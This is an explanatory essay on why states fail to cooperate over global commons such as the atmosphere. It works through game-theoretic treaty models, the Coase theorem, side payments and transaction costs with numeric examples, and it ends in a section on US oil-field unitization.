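# Why States Fail to Coordinate on Global Commons: Transaction Costs, Short-Term Incentives and the Circularity Problem

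## Resources no state owns and the bargain states do not strike

Global commons are resources that lie outside any state's jurisdiction and that many states use. Lawyers traditionally count four: the high seas, the atmosphere, Antarctica and outer space. Hagen and Crombez (2018) explain in *Governance of the global commons* that these places became commons when their resources were either very hard to appropriate or so plentiful that exclusive control was not worth the trouble. That has changed. Fishing fleets can now empty a stretch of ocean, and the air can absorb only so much carbon dioxide before the climate shifts. States would often all be better off if they all held back, but they often fail to agree to do so. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have proposed several explanations, and the remedy depends a good deal on which is right.

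### What kind of good the atmosphere is

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it at reasonable cost, and rival if one user's consumption leaves less for the rest.

| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good (a loaf of bread) | Club good (a theatre performance) |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool resource (fish in the sea) | Public good (national defence) |

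The atmosphere belongs in two of these cells, depending on which of its services is meant. As a sink for emissions, it is a common-pool resource because no state can exclude the others and every tonne one state emits leaves less room for the rest. A stable climate is a public good because no state can be excluded from it and one state's enjoyment of it takes nothing away from another's. Overusing the sink is the same thing as underproviding a stable climate. Hagen and Crombez place the atmosphere well towards the rival end of a rough scale, past outer space and Antarctica. That placement fits the sink better than the climate.

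An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who takes it. The owner of a coal plant pays for the coal but not for the warming it causes, which affects the whole world. Similarly, a government that weighs only its own country's interest counts the damage to that country and ignores the damage to others.

Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* says the temptation arises when what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others do, a member loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's choice has little effect on anyone else's. Some members may then provide a good that others enjoy without contributing, or nobody may provide it, in which case the problem exists even though nobody is free-riding.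 The entry classifies climate change as a free-rider problem among nations, assuming that nations persist through time and eventually suffer from their own emissions. Among living individuals, it may be worse than a free-rider problem, because people who are now old and rich pass most of the harm to the young and the future poor, and so would not themselves gain from general restraint.

### What sovereignty adds

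Inside a country, a government can tax smoke or license fishing boats whether or not each polluter and fisherman agrees. No one has this power over states, which can decline to join a treaty. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates obligations for an outside state only if that state consents expressly and in writing. The Convention also voids any treaty that one state extracts from another by unlawful force.

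A state that joins a treaty must perform it in good faith, but if it commits a serious breach, the other parties' main remedy is to suspend or end the treaty. This is a real threat in a trade agreement, because one country can close its market to the offender alone. It works badly for the atmosphere, because states that resume emitting to punish a defaulter also harm all the innocent parties. In his presidential address *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) called the obstacle that sovereignty poses to a climate treaty the "Westphalian dilemma", after the peace of 1648 to which lawyers conventionally trace the sovereign state. In his view, no market or governmental mechanism can deal effectively with global public goods.

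Customary international law is an exception to the rule about consent. It grows out of the general practice of states and binds even those that never signed a treaty. In an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, described the atmosphere and the high seas as "global environmental commons". It held that every state owes all the others a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each wrongdoer separately. Caroline Foster's *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* gives the example of the United States, which is bound by custom relating to climate change even after it leaves the Paris Agreement. It is doubtful that this alters states' incentives much. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International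 Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* points out that the opinion is weighty but non-binding. A duty of diligence is also much looser than a quota in tonnes, and no authority above states can make them comply with either.

### Ten states and one atmosphere

In a simple example, ten identical states share an atmosphere, and each decides once whether to cut its emissions. A cut costs the acting state 4.5 (in arbitrary units) and gives each of the ten states, including itself, a benefit of 1. Each cut therefore produces a total benefit of 10, a net gain of 5.5 for the world, but the acting state loses 3.5.

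If *k* of the other nine states cut, a state that joins them receives *k* + 1 − 4.5, or *k* − 3.5, while one that abstains receives *k*. Abstaining is better by 3.5 whatever *k* is, so ten self-interested states all abstain and each receives 0. If all ten cut, each would gain 5.5, for a total of 55.

Full cooperation is also easy to spoil. If one of the ten states drops out, its payoff rises from 5.5 to 9, while the payoff for each of the other nine falls to 4.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the economist Vilfredo Pareto making the same observation in 1916, that when only one person ignores a restraint, the community loses very little and that person gains a lot.

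Real states are not identical. The International Court of Justice noted that they have contributed to greenhouse gas concentrations, and suffer from them, to significantly different degrees. The example also assumes that everyone knows the costs and benefits, that states choose only once, and that the tenth cut is worth as much as the first. It is useful because it isolates one incentive, which remains in considerably more realistic versions of the example.

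Two works of the 1960s made this pattern a central question of social science. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that users of an open resource each ignore the harm they do to the others and together ruin it, unless a government regulates the resource or someone comes to own it. Neither remedy is available to states that share an atmosphere. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational members of a large group will not act on their common interest unless they are coerced or receive a separate reward for contributing.

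Elinor Ostrom recalls in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that Olson's argument came to be called the "zero contribution thesis". Olson did not apply it in full to small groups. Ten states are what he called an intermediate group, in which no member gains enough to act alone but each is big enough for the others to notice what it does. He thought such a group might, or equally well might not, obtain its collective good, and could never do so without some coordination, so his theory does not predict whether the ten states will succeed.

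### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The ten-state example is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Seen by any one state, with the other nine moving together for simplicity, the payoffs are these:

| Prisoner's dilemma | The other nine cut | The other nine abstain |
|---|---|---|
| **This state cuts** | 5.5 | −3.5 |
| **This state abstains** | 9 | 0 |

In both columns the lower number is the better one. The state does best by abstaining whether or not it trusts the others.

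Suppose instead that each state receives 10 if all ten act and nothing if even one abstains. Acting still costs each state 4.5. Eradicating an infectious disease comes close to this all-or-nothing case, since a single country that still harbors the disease can reinfect the rest.

| Assurance game | The other nine act | The other nine abstain |
|---|---|---|
| **This state acts** | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| **This state abstains** | 0 | 0 |

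Full cooperation is still worth 55, but every state is now pivotal, meaning that the whole arrangement fails without its contribution, so a state that expects all the others to act is no longer tempted to abstain. But acting is worthwhile only if the state believes there is more than a 45% chance that all nine others will act. If it judges each of them independently, it needs to be about 92% sure of each one. Universal abstention is therefore also stable, and ten states that all want to cooperate can remain stuck in it.

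David Hume argued in a passage from 1739–40, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. He thought a thousand people could not reach such an agreement because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

What a treaty has to do depends on which game the states are playing. In an assurance game it has to reassure them, because no state wants to leave if it can see the others' preparations and believes what it sees. In a prisoner's dilemma a state that fully trusts its partners still gains 3.5 by cheating them, so the treaty has to change the payoffs. Doing so can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the nine states that cut could impose a penalty of 4 on the one that abstained, its payoff from abstaining would fall from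 9 to 5, below the 5.5 it gets by cutting. If no other state cut, none would impose the penalty, and abstaining would still be best. But some state has to be willing to impose the penalty, and doing so may lower its own payoff too.

### The Coase theorem and the unclaimed 55

According to a well-known argument, the ten states should not need any of this. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase objected to treating pollution as a harm that A does to B and asking how to restrain A, because restraining A harms A. The sensible aim is to avoid the greater harm, and if the parties can bargain freely, they will do so on their own.

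This became the Coase theorem. In the careful version that Medema (2020) gives in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, rational parties who face no transaction costs will reach an efficient use of resources however the law first distributes the rights. Reaching the *same* efficient use under every distribution requires further assumptions, such as that a party's wealth does not limit what it can offer. The distribution of rights still determines who pays whom.

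The ten-state numbers can illustrate this. A cut leaves the state that makes it 3.5 worse off and is worth 9 to the other nine together. If each state has a right to emit, the others can pay it a sum between 3.5 and 9 to cut, and all ten are better off. If a state must instead buy the others' permission to emit, it also cuts, because it would pay at most 3.5 for permission and they would want at least 9. With ten identical states, no money needs to change hands, because each can agree to cut in return for cuts by the other nine.

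The failure of the ten to bargain for joint action worth 55 would have surprised Coase less than some of his followers. Medema recounts that George Stigler named the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook, and that Coase never regarded it as the main point of his article. Coase used a world of free bargaining as a convenient fiction, and gave about two-thirds of the article to the world in which coordination is costly. Economists still disagree about what the theorem claims, and one critic said it applied only in a "transactions costs-free fairyland". The theorem helps diagnose this case, because if the ten leave 55 unclaimed, at least one of its conditions must be failing.

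Undefined rights may be one reason states do not strike a bargain. Libecap (2016), in *Coasean Bargaining to Address Environmental Externalities*, points out that where nobody has defined the rights to a resource, there are no recognized parties to a trade. States are easy to identify, but they dispute how much each is entitled to emit. The 2025 advisory opinion moves some of the entitlement towards those who suffer the harm. It does not create a right that anyone could price and sell, because the Court held that the wrong is a state's breach of its duties, not the emissions themselves.

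The requirement that everyone agree may be another reason states fail to strike a bargain. The ten could write a treaty that takes effect only when all of them have ratified it. A state that refused would then get 0 instead of 9, because its refusal would block the treaty. Olson considered such a rule in a footnote and thought it would fail, because anyone who can block the deal can demand a bribe not to. In the example, the last state to sign could demand almost 49.5, the whole gain of the other nine. Since any of the ten can try this, there may be no deal. Hagen and Crombez, following Ostrom and her colleagues, list this among the main difficulties of governing global commons, because treaties depend on voluntary assent and governments can hold out for special privileges before they join.

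Researchers give four main explanations for why states do not strike this bargain, and the four are compatible. The first is participation. A state outside the treaty benefits from the members' cuts without making its own, and Nordhaus found that without sanctions on outsiders, the only stable coalitions are those that cut very little. The second is transaction costs, which can use up much of the 55 before anyone has reduced emissions. The third is time horizons, since a cut costs money now and brings benefits decades later, often under a different government. The fourth is circularity. An institution able to make the ten states cooperate would solve the problem, but they would have to cooperate to create it.

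## Why few states join a treaty that no one can enforce

A treaty that no one can enforce lasts only as long as its members want to stay in it. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing if each member prefers to stay in and each outsider prefers not to join. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) concludes that these treaties can do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share the resource. Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993) finds that stable treaties exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

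### Join first, cut second

The model has two stages. In the first, each state decides whether to join the treaty. In the second, the members choose the cuts that maximize their joint payoff, and each outsider does whatever is best for itself. Because states can foresee the outcome of the second stage, the model is solved by starting there and working backwards.

Let *m* be the number of members, *V*(*m*) the payoff of each member and *W*(*m*) the payoff of each outsider. A treaty with *m* members is stable if it meets two conditions:

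- Internal stability, meaning that no member gains by leaving: *V*(*m*) ≥ *W*(*m* − 1)
- External stability, meaning that no outsider gains by joining: *W*(*m*) > *V*(*m* + 1)

The strict inequality in the external condition reflects a convention that a state joins if it is indifferent.

*International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment* (Hong and Karp, 2012) sets out the simplest version of the model, which fits the earlier example of ten states, where a cut costs 4.5 and brings every state 1. A state outside the treaty still never cuts. Members count the benefits to one another, so a cut is worth *m* to a group of *m* members, and they cut only if there are at least five of them.

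| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Each outsider gets | An outsider that joined would get | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 33 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 9 | – | – | 55 |

Only a treaty with five members is stable. If one of the five left, each cut by the other four would cost 4.5 but bring those four only 4 in total, so they would stop cutting, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. An outsider has no reason to join, since its payoff would fall from 5 to 1.5. The ten states' combined payoff is 27.5, half of what it would be if they all cut.

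A larger treaty unravels because no single member is needed to keep the others cutting. If one of six members leaves, the other five continue to cut, and the leaver's payoff rises from 1.5 to 5. A treaty with fewer than four members achieves nothing, and one more signature would not change that. States are therefore indifferent between joining and staying out, and only the convention about how indifferent states act rules such a treaty out.

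Every state would rather be one of the five outsiders than one of the five members. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that the decision to cut is a prisoner's dilemma, but the decision to join is a game of chicken. Each state hopes that others will sign, but if too few do, it is better off signing itself. There are 252 ways to choose five states from ten, and the model does not determine which five will sign.

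The model also assumes that members keep their promises, but Barrett argues that this assumption makes little difference. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating. He assumes that every state can see what the others do. If they can, the main difficulty is getting states to join.

### Why larger gains can mean a smaller treaty

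Suppose each cut now brings every state 2 instead of 1 and still costs the state that makes it 4.5. No state cuts on its own, but three members are now enough for a treaty, because their three cuts bring each of them 6. Each member then gains 1.5 and each outsider 6, for a total of 46.5. If all ten states cut, the total would be 155. The states gain more in total than before, but their share of the possible gain falls from 50% to 30%, and the shortfall rises from 27.5 to 108.5.

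The treaty shrinks because members are deterred from leaving only by the prospect that the others will then stop cutting. As cuts become more valuable, a smaller group finds it worthwhile to continue, so a state can leave a fairly large treaty without losing the benefit of the others' cuts. Under Hong and Karp's general rule for this model, the number of members is the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to one state, rounded up to a whole number.

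Under this rule, making cuts cheaper can leave the world worse off. If the benefit is 1 and the cost of a cut falls from 4.5 to 3.9, the stable treaty loses a member and the world's total net benefit falls from 27.5 to 24.4. Hong and Karp show that investing in cheaper abatement can reduce participation in this way, and potentially everyone's welfare.

All states may join when they have little to gain. If a cut costs 9.5, all ten states join, because not even nine would cut without the tenth, but their total gain is only 5. In a more extreme example from Barrett, each of 150 countries pays 149 to cooperate, and its cooperation brings every country a benefit of 1. All 150 can sustain cooperation, but each gains only 1. Barrett concluded that nearly 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small, "when a global agreement isn't really needed."

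How far this result generalizes depends on how the cost of cutting rises. In the ten-state example a state cuts or it doesn't. In a smoother example of Barrett's, which the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, published with a worked table, each state chooses how much to cut, and every extra tonne costs it more than the last. State *i* receives

*wQ* − *cq*²/2,

where *q* is its own cut, *Q* is the total of all cuts, *w* is the benefit to each state of one unit and *c* sets how fast costs rise. With ten states, *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25, a state acting alone cuts 40 units, since that is where its own marginal cost equals its own marginal benefit. All ten states together then get 38,000. If they cooperated fully, each would cut 400 and together they would get 200,000.

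The stable treaty has three members, which cut 120 each while the seven outsiders continue to cut 40. Each member gets 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200. An outsider that joined as a fourth member would get only 5,600, so it stays out. Together the ten states get 57,200, which is about 12% of the way from no cooperation to full cooperation. The treaty has three members whatever the values of *w* and *c*, as long as there are at least three states. When the gains from full cooperation are larger, the treaty stays the same size and the states miss out on more.

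Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, generalize the smooth example by varying how steeply costs rise. Three states join if marginal cost rises in proportion to the cut, only two if it rises faster than that, and nearly all of them if it hardly rises at all. The gains from cooperation do not steadily increase or decrease as marginal cost rises more steeply. Karp and Sakamoto therefore reject the general claim that cooperation is lowest where it is most valuable, and they seem right. Stable treaties are often small in these models, but the inverse link between gains and membership holds only for particular cost curves, so applying it to the climate requires knowing the real cost curve.

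### Staying away when bargaining is free

According to the Coase theorem, the ten states should reach an efficient deal if bargaining has no transaction costs. Three decades after *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson returned to this claim with the economist Avinash Dixit in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997). They argue that earlier writers had not taken the word "voluntary" seriously enough. If agreements are voluntary, so is taking part in the negotiations. Each party must first decide on its own whether to come, and only those who come bargain with one another.

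The two-stage treaty model already has this form. Its members reach the best deal for them as a group, without transaction costs and with perfect compliance, but half of the 55 is still lost because the other five states do not join.

Even that half depends on five states volunteering. If ten identical states decide at the same moment and have no way to settle which of them will join, it is natural to suppose that they all behave alike and that each joins with the same probability. Hong and Karp derive the condition that this probability has to satisfy. A state that joins gains 0.5 if exactly four others have joined, because its signature then brings the treaty to life. It loses 3.5 if five or more others have joined, because the treaty would have worked without it. For the state to be indifferent, these must balance:

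0.5 × P(exactly 4 of the other 9 join) = 3.5 × P(5 or more of the other 9 join)

Each state therefore joins with a probability of about 11.6%. The chance that at least five of the ten join is then about 0.3%, so there is almost never a treaty, even though talking is free. Hong and Karp found that when a cut costs a state only slightly more than it benefits that state, joining needlessly loses it very little, so participation is high and free-riding nearly disappears.

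Dixit and Olson likewise found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but the efficient outcome disappeared when they added even very small transaction costs.

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) discusses two replies from defenders of the Coase theorem. They argue that the theorem requires well-defined property rights, and that nobody has a right to exclude others from a public good. They also argue that Dixit and Olson's game does have efficient equilibria, and that it is unclear why the players can't coordinate on one. Ellingsen and Paltseva tried to answer both replies with an example in which exclusion is possible and there is no efficient equilibrium in pure strategies (where no player chooses at random).

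Two families share an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each of them, while a cheaper one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable, each gains 8. But one family can refuse to discuss it until the other has bought a cable, then negotiate to pay half of what access is worth to it. The family that buys alone does better with the cheap cable, which leaves it with a gain of 5 instead of 4. The island gets the worse cable because the other family gains 10 by refusing to talk, instead of the 8 it would gain by sharing the good one.

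The example assumes that a family can commit to not listening, and that a family that does so cannot make the first offer. Ellingsen and Paltseva concede that the second assumption is debatable. Their later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, narrows the claim. In its model, two parties always reach an efficient deal, even if participation is voluntary, but with more than two parties, as in climate negotiations, there are cases in which every consistent equilibrium is inefficient.

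*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) tests Dixit and Olson's game in an experiment. Outcomes fell short of full efficiency, as the theory predicts, but voluntary participation reduced efficiency less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly in larger groups. People in experiments are evidently more willing to participate than the model predicts. This may not hold for governments, which answer to voters and ministries that may not reward them for participating.

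This makes it hard to explain the failure of climate treaties by transaction costs alone. Better information, a skilled secretariat and cheap monitoring would make it easier for members to agree, but in the model they already agree perfectly. Counting the inability to compel attendance as a transaction cost would save the theorem, but only by making the term mean whatever stops people from reaching a deal. Transaction costs still matter, because Dixit and Olson's result implies that small ones can prevent an efficient outcome that would otherwise have been possible. They also outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency, but sovereign states have no one to apply it.

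### Would one exit bring the treaty down?

Other economists have reached much more hopeful conclusions from similar payoffs. In the 1990s Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens showed that, under certain conditions, states can divide the gains from full cooperation so that no state or group of states would do better on its own. Economists call the set of such divisions the core. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts this "grand stable coalition" thesis with the "small stable coalitions" thesis of Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco.

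The difference comes from what a state expects the other members to do when it leaves. In Barrett's model, it expects them to keep cooperating whenever that suits them. In Chander and Tulkens's setting, it expects them to stop cooperating and each act alone. With ten states, a state that leaves then gets 0 instead of 5.5, so it stays. A group would not gain by leaving either. If nine states left together and cooperated among themselves, each would get 4.5, so full cooperation is stable.

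But if one state leaves anyway, the other nine can carry out the threat and get 0 each, or keep cutting and get 4.5 each. Carrying out the threat would lower their combined payoff by 40.5, and the state that left knows this. The threat is credible only if the remaining members would be better off without the treaty, which in this example means that no more than four remain. The stable treaty therefore still has five members. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, complains that assumptions of this kind have the effect of "shooting the problem dead."

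Chander and Tulkens's result is still useful because it separates two difficulties. It is possible to divide the gains so that every state prefers the agreement to no cooperation at all, but it is much harder to make states believe that no cooperation is the alternative. A treaty can, for example, include a clause that it takes effect only if enough states ratify it, but this helps only if the members would really let the treaty lapse.

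In later models, states can choose more than once. Countries in Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) emit and invest in green technology over time, while those in Karp and Sakamoto's model can scrap a treaty and negotiate a new one. The second model suggests why the threat might sometimes be credible. If one state drops out of a large treaty, the others may abandon it because they hope to negotiate a better one. In the ten-state example, the remaining nine would give up 4.5 each only if they expected to return to nearly 5.5 fairly soon.

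This requires patient states and what Karp and Sakamoto call "sober optimism." If states think that success is very unlikely, the other nine will keep the treaty they have, so a member can leave safely. If they think the next successful treaty will come soon, members of a good treaty may leave in the hope of being outsiders next time. Between these extremes, a large treaty can follow a series of small, short-lived ones. The model assumes that any single member can reopen the whole negotiation, which gives each state considerable power to destroy a treaty. Since many beliefs are consistent with the same payoffs, the theory shows that a large treaty is possible, but not that it is likely.

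### Unequal states and side payments

Members could pay outsiders who would otherwise lose by joining. Suppose five of the ten identical states have irrevocably committed themselves to the treaty. A cut by an outsider is worth 5 in total to the five members and costs the outsider 3.5 after counting its own benefit. If the members pay each outsider 3.5, or slightly more, all ten states cut. With a payment of 3.5, each member gets 2, each paid state gets 9, and the ten states together gain the full 55.

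If the five are free to leave, however, one of them will. The remaining four would stop making cuts of their own, but a cut by another state would still be worth 4 to them, so they would pay all six outsiders to cut, including the one that had just left. That state would get 5 instead of 2. No more states leave after that, and each of the four payers gets 0.75. The world total is 33, only 5.5 more than without side payments.

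Carraro and Siniscalco similarly concluded that self-financed transfers can enlarge a treaty, and can even bring in every country, but only with some form of commitment. Carraro was still doubtful five years later, arguing in *The Structure of International Environmental Agreements* (1998) that a treaty signed by every country is quite unlikely even if the negotiators combine several issues and offer transfers.

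Unequal states can do worse or better than identical ones, depending on whether they can make side payments. Suppose a cut still brings the world 10, but two vulnerable states receive 4 each and the other eight only 0.25 each. Without side payments, only the two vulnerable states join and cut, and the world total is 11, less than the 27.5 that ten identical states achieved. With side payments, the two can together pay each of the others 4.25 for a cut that is worth 8 to them. All ten then cut, and the total is 55. Neither payer will leave, because the other would then stop the payments rather than pay 4.25 for a cut worth only 4 to it.

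This result depends on favorable numbers. If three states were equally vulnerable instead of two, any two of them would still find it worthwhile to pay, so the third could leave and enjoy the benefits. Free-riding would then shift from the states that cut emissions to the states that pay for the cuts. Barrett (2000) describes the payments in the ozone treaty similarly, as shifting the problem from reducing rich countries' emissions to getting rich countries to pay poor ones.

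Published results are mixed on how differences between countries affect treaties. Libecap's (2013) review of the field, *Addressing Global Environmental Externalities*, reports some models in which differences in expected damage or patience make treaties smaller or less valuable, and others in which differences help by creating room for trade. The models in which differences help generally rely on transfers. Libecap criticizes the literature for saying little about the cost of negotiating those transfers, and for treating each country as a single player when a government has to satisfy many competing interests at home.

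### Few members cutting deeply or many cutting a little

So far the members have always chosen the cuts that are best for them as a group. The size of these cuts is part of what drives states away, and a treaty that required smaller cuts might keep more states in. Libecap, following a 2002 paper by Barrett, describes this as a choice between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" cooperation.

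The smooth example from the FAO shows how this can work. If the members agree to count only 35% of their joint benefit when they decide how much to cut, each state in a ten-state treaty cuts 140 units instead of 400 and gets 11,550. If one state left, the other nine would follow the same rule and cut only 126 units each, and the state that left would get 11,540, very slightly less than if it had stayed. The world total with all ten members is 115,500, about twice the 57,200 under the ambitious three-member treaty but still far below 200,000.

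Once together, the ten members would all prefer to cut more, since each would get 20,000 from the ambitious treaty if it held. They have to resist deepening the agreement because doing so would cause states to leave. Asking for smaller cuts does not always help, however. In the original ten-state example, where the cost per unit does not rise with the size of the cut, asking every member for a third of a cut reduces the gain from staying and the gain from leaving in the same proportion, so it does not keep any state from leaving.

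States could also form several treaties. Most of these models allow only one at a time, but a second makes a large difference in the ten-state example. Suppose five states have formed a treaty, and the other five, which are getting 5 each, form another. All ten now cut and get 5.5 each. If a state left either treaty, its four former partners would stop cutting but the other five would continue, so it would get 5. No state therefore leaves, and together the ten get the full 55, which a single treaty of ten could not sustain. Libecap cites work on regional agreements in which Geir Asheim and colleagues also argue that two smaller treaties may provide more than one large one. The arrangement is fragile because it relies on each state being pivotal in its own group, and real groups of states seldom divide so neatly.

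Karp and Sakamoto cite a count of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements between 1800 and 2018, including amendments and protocols, and note that member countries usually comply. Some economists speak of a "paradox of international agreements," because theory predicts that treaties will be small and weak. But broad membership and good compliance are what one would expect if states sign only shallow treaties, which require what they would have done anyway. Barrett (2000) argues that when a treaty is negotiated by consensus, free-riding takes the form of every party doing too little, so it can persist even when every state has joined. To judge whether a treaty works, one has to compare what its members do with what they would have done without it, and the number of signatures gives almost no information about that.

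## What it costs states to reach and keep an agreement

So far the ten states have bargained at no cost. They knew what each cut would cost, agreed on terms immediately and could see who was complying. For real states, each of these steps takes money, staff and time, and the total can exceed the agreement's benefits.

### The bill for a treaty

Transaction costs are the costs of finding, negotiating, monitoring and enforcing an agreement, as distinct from the cost of the restraint it requires. Before talks begin, states have to find out how much harm they are doing, who suffers it and what it would cost to stop. Then they have to bargain, and the harm continues while they do. It can also be expensive to arrange side payments to states that would otherwise lose, because states have to work out who owes how much to whom and deliver the money. The payment itself is not a transaction cost, since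 one state receives what another pays. Once the agreement is in force, its members have to monitor one another and enforce the terms against any member that breaks them.

For the ten states, moving from the stable five-member treaty to full cooperation is worth 27.5. If every pair of states has to negotiate its own terms at a cost of 0.5, and monitoring costs another 10, the 45 pairs bring the total cost to 22.5 + 10 = 32.5, which is more than the states would gain. If each state instead negotiates only with one central body, there are ten negotiations and the total cost is 5 + 10 = 15. The states then keep 12.5 of the gain, though someone first has to pay to create the body.

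The saving grows quickly with the number of states. Twenty states form 190 pairs, and the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. But lower transaction costs make full cooperation worthwhile only for the ten states as a group, and each state would still rather let the other nine make the cuts.

Hidden information can prevent a worthwhile agreement even when the talks cost nothing. Suppose a cut costs one state either 4.5 or 8, with equal probability, and only that state knows which. The state gains 1 from its own cut, so it needs a payment of at least 3.5 or 7 to agree. The cut is worth 9 to the other nine states. If they offer 7, the state always accepts and they gain 2. If they offer 3.5, it accepts half the time and they gain 2.75 on average. So they offer 3.5, and if the cost is 8, the state refuses and a cut worth 10 to the world doesn't happen. The others can't rely on the state's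 word that its cost is high, because it would also say so if the cost were low, to get the larger payment.

### An idea from the study of firms

Before Coase applied transaction costs to pollution, he used them in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) to explain why firms exist if markets work well. He argued that finding a trading partner and agreeing on a price costs something, and that an employer who can direct staff avoids paying this cost for every task.

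The economist Oliver Williamson turned this into a theory of which arrangement suits which transaction. He put most weight on investments that lose their value outside a particular relationship. A supplier may have many possible customers until it builds a plant to serve just one of them. That customer can then demand a lower price, a danger known as hold-up. Uncertainty and the frequency of dealings also matter in his theory. Firms can protect themselves against hold-up by merging, by writing long contracts or by giving each other a "hostage", something of value that a party forfeits if it breaks its word.

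Economists call this body of work transaction cost economics or the new economics of organization, among other names. *International institutions and the new economics of organization* (Yarbrough and Yarbrough, 1990) reviewed it for scholars of international relations. One of its themes is "private ordering", in which parties settle disputes through their own negotiation and arbitration instead of relying on a court. States have to do this most of the time, which helps explain why the theory attracted people who study them. But two firms that keep holding each other up can merge, which states rarely do.

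Robert Keohane, a political scientist, had already applied the argument to world politics in *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) and *After Hegemony* (1984). A regime is a set of rules and procedures that states accept in some area, such as trade. Keohane in effect inverted the Coase theorem. World politics has poor information, costly bargaining and no firm law of liability, so states have a reason to want institutions that make up for these defects. As Terry Moe summarizes the argument in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), institutions supply information, rules and principles, which lower transaction costs and help states enforce agreements without a central authority. The central body in the ten-state example is an institution of this kind. It would be even more worthwhile if the same states had many matters to settle, because they could use it for all of them.

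### A treaty as a contract over costs and benefits

Keohane's argument explains why states might want an institution, but not when they will fail to get one. Libecap tried to fill this gap in his 2013 review, where he treats a treaty as a contract among national leaders that assigns property rights. He uses "property rights" broadly to include fishing quotas and any other treaty rule that settles who bears the costs of restraint and who receives the benefits. Transaction costs are the costs of establishing and maintaining these rights. The people who gain most from restraint demand the rights, and leaders supply them by signing agreements when this serves their interests at home.

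Four factors raise the costs, and Libecap attaches a prediction to each:

| Factor | How it obstructs a deal | Agreement is less likely when... |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific uncertainty | States cannot work out what they would gain or lose | the size, timing and distribution of the harm, or the cost of preventing it, are less certain |
| Differing preferences and perceptions | States want different amounts of restraint | the parties disagree more about what control is worth and what it costs |
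| Asymmetric information | Some parties know things that they cannot credibly tell the rest | parties differ more in what they know about contributions to the harm, nature's response or compliance |
| Non-compliance and new entry | Cheats and newcomers take the gains from others' restraint | the parties expect more violations and more newcomers |

Libecap places international problems on a scale from low to high transaction costs. National parks that foreigners value are at the low end, because foreigners need to deal with only one government. Peru, for example, created the Manú park in 1973 and receives outside funds for restricting land use there. The convention on trade in endangered species and the ozone treaty are in the middle. Tuna that cross whole oceans are at the high end, and greenhouse gases are higher still.

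The same four factors operate inside each state. Libecap (2007), in *Open-Access Losses and Delay in the Assignment of Property Rights*, describes bargaining within groups, then among the groups in a country, then among countries, with each stage harder than the last. Politicians who want to restrain an industry have to compensate those who would lose, but taxpayers resent obvious gifts, so politicians disguise the payments, often as exemptions that weaken the rules. They also have good reasons to wait, since delay lets them see more clearly who will gain.

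An agreement among American oil states shows how bargaining within a state can limit bargaining between states. From 1933 to 1972 these states coordinated production through an interstate compact, which recommended a total and divided it among them. Libecap points out that they knew higher prices would benefit them all, so uncertainty was not a serious obstacle. But each state kept the power to set its own output. Texas could have met its quota efficiently by closing its highest-cost wells. Their owners had political influence, so Texas exempted those wells and restricted lower-cost producers from outside the state.

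### Oil fields with many owners

Oil fields in the United States are a good place to test these ideas because they are commons with detailed records. A landowner does not own the oil under the land until someone brings it to the surface, and oil flows underground toward any well that lowers the pressure. Each firm with a lease above the field therefore hurries to drill before its neighbors do. Fast pumping releases the natural gas that keeps the oil mobile, which leaves much of the oil in the rock.

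The usual remedy is unitization, in which firms let a single operator run the whole field and share the revenue. The gains can be very large. In 1914, the US Bureau of Mines put the cost of excess wells and equipment at a quarter of the value of the country's oil output. In 1926, a federal board estimated that firms were recovering 20 to 25% of the oil and could recover nearly 90% with more restraint. Partial agreements are wasteful too. In the Slaughter field in Texas, firms formed 28 separate operating areas. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) reports some 427 injection wells along the boundaries between them. These wells cost more than $150 million and served only to keep oil from crossing the boundaries.

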